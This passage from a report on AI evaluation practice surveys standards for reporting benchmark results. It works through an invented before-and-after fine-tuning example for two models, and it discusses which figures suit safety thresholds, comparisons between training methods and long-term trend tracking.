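Other groups have focused on reporting. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) proposes a checklist of 28 criteria in six categories for developers who publish safety test results. This first version covers only chemical and biological evaluations. Every Eval Ever is a shared file format and public collection of results. It can store both totals and results for individual items, and it records who ran the test and with what settings.

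*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines that collection with descriptions of benchmarks and models. In this system, every score has a path that ends in the scoring rule. For example, GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH" is listed as accuracy on a set called MATH-500, as reported by the company Artificial Analysis. With a similar label, the Llama user could have seen that 9.57 and 18.61 were on different scales. However, evaluators may leave fields blank.

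None of these documents appears to set a rule for reporting before-and-after change in fine-tuned models. They call for or allow consistent marking, uncertainty estimates and item-level results, but there doesn't seem to be an AI counterpart to CONSORT's item 26.

### What developers and researchers publish now

Reuel and colleagues also measured current reporting practice in a collection of about 102,000 results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. Where a developer and an outside group had reported the same result, 16.6% of these settings were filled in for the outside groups and none for the developers. A setting may be missing only because nobody copied it into the collection, but readers who rely on the collection still can't use it.

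For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one organisation had reported a result. Where several had, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Comparing one organisation's score before training with another's after training is therefore risky, even when both name the same benchmark.

Three fine-tuning papers from 2026 show which details matter. In *SAVeR²*, Sun and colleagues give scores for individual tests as well as averages, so readers can convert the losses to other units. But they report refusals of harmless prompts separately from the main results, so it is hard to see both effects of the training on the same version of the model. Xie and colleagues' below-chance score on MMLU-Pro would be easier to explain with a count of refused, unfinished and unreadable answers. Harmon and colleagues give the most detail about individual changes, and because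 they print their formula for correcting for chance, readers can find the error in their worked example.

Developers of the most capable models publish their safety tests in model reports, also called system cards. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three such reports from spring 2025 with STREAM. It notes that several developers already share many details of their evaluations with outside bodies such as national AI safety institutes. These developers have already written the details down, so publishing more would mostly mean deciding what is safe to release.

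### A report for models A and B

A complete report of the two invented models' results fits in one table. In this example, the evaluators checked all 400 answer keys and found no faults, and they had chosen normalised gain as the scaled measure before testing the fine-tuned models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Items in the test | 400 | 400 |
| Right before training | 200 (50%) | 360 (90%) |
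| Right after training | 240 (60%) | 380 (95%) |
| Gain in percentage points (95% interval) | 10 (5.7 to 14.3) | 5 (2.3 to 7.7) |
| Newly right, newly wrong | 60, 20 | 26, 6 |
| Guessing floor | 25% | 25% |
| Ceiling | 100% | 100% |
| Refusals before, after | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Normalised gain (95% interval) | 20% (12% to 28%) | 50% (28% to 68%) |
| Formula for normalised gain | (after − before) / (ceiling − before), no clipping | same |
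| Version of the scale | answer key 1.0 and marking program 1.0, both times | same |

Normalised gain suits this report because it shows that B got rid of half its errors, which readers might miss in the raw gains. Normalised gain is unstable for a model that starts with only a handful of errors, so the plan could specify that the evaluators will publish the counts alone in that case.

The intervals apply to one trained copy of each model, so a developer who wants to recommend the training method should also report the number of training runs and the spread of their final scores.

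The zeros for refusals are worth reporting because they show that the models attempted every question they newly got wrong.

Readers can calculate most of the table from four counts: the number of items, the number right before training, the number newly right and the number newly wrong. These are enough to check the raw and scaled gains and estimate their intervals. Readers can also calculate the log-odds gains from the totals alone, and the chance-corrected gains if they have the floor. A paper with very little space could print the four counts, the floor, the ceiling and the refusals, and let readers calculate the rest.

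A reader needs the marks for each item to estimate ability with an item response model, allow for questions that share a source, or compare A's changes with B's on the same questions. The developer can publish these marks as a file of 400 lines, each with an item number and the marks before and after training.

Such a file can omit the questions and the models' answers. Leaving them out keeps the test out of future training data and is safer for tests of dangerous knowledge. Transcripts would let outsiders check the marking too, but they could reveal the questions and answers.

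### Which figure suits which decision

A safety threshold concerns the level a model has reached, so the developer should look at the score after training rather than the size of the gain. Suppose the developer's policy requires extra safeguards for any model that scores 62% or more on this test. A's final score is 60%, but its 95% interval runs from about 55% to 65%, so the developer can't be confident that A is below the threshold. The developer should also count refusals separately, because a user who gets around them may reach an ability that the score doesn't show.

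The threshold and the score must be on the same scale, and that scale should stay fixed. A limit set at the 90th percentile of a leaderboard would rise whenever stronger models were added, allowing each new model to be more dangerous than the last. A raw limit of 62% becomes 49.3 after correction for guessing, so a company that compared a corrected score with the raw limit could let a model through by mistake.

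To choose between training methods, a developer can train copies of one model with each method and compare their final raw scores on the same questions. Any scale that preserves the order of the scores ranks the methods the same way, so on a single test a scaled gain adds nothing to the comparison. With several tests, the developer should decide in advance how much weight to give each one, preferably based on the work the model will do.

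Raw scores from one benchmark can't track a trend over several years, because models reach the ceiling and evaluators move to harder tests. An ability index such as the ECI can connect the old tests to the new ones. The analyst should use one version of the index throughout and publish the version number or date, along with the raw scores used to compute the index. Before claiming that progress has sped up, the analyst should also check the trend on another scale, such as METR's time horizon.

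Developers can make later comparisons easier by keeping the models' original answers. If someone corrects the answer key or improves the marking program, the developer can mark the saved answers again and recalculate both scores. This works even if the original model is no longer available.
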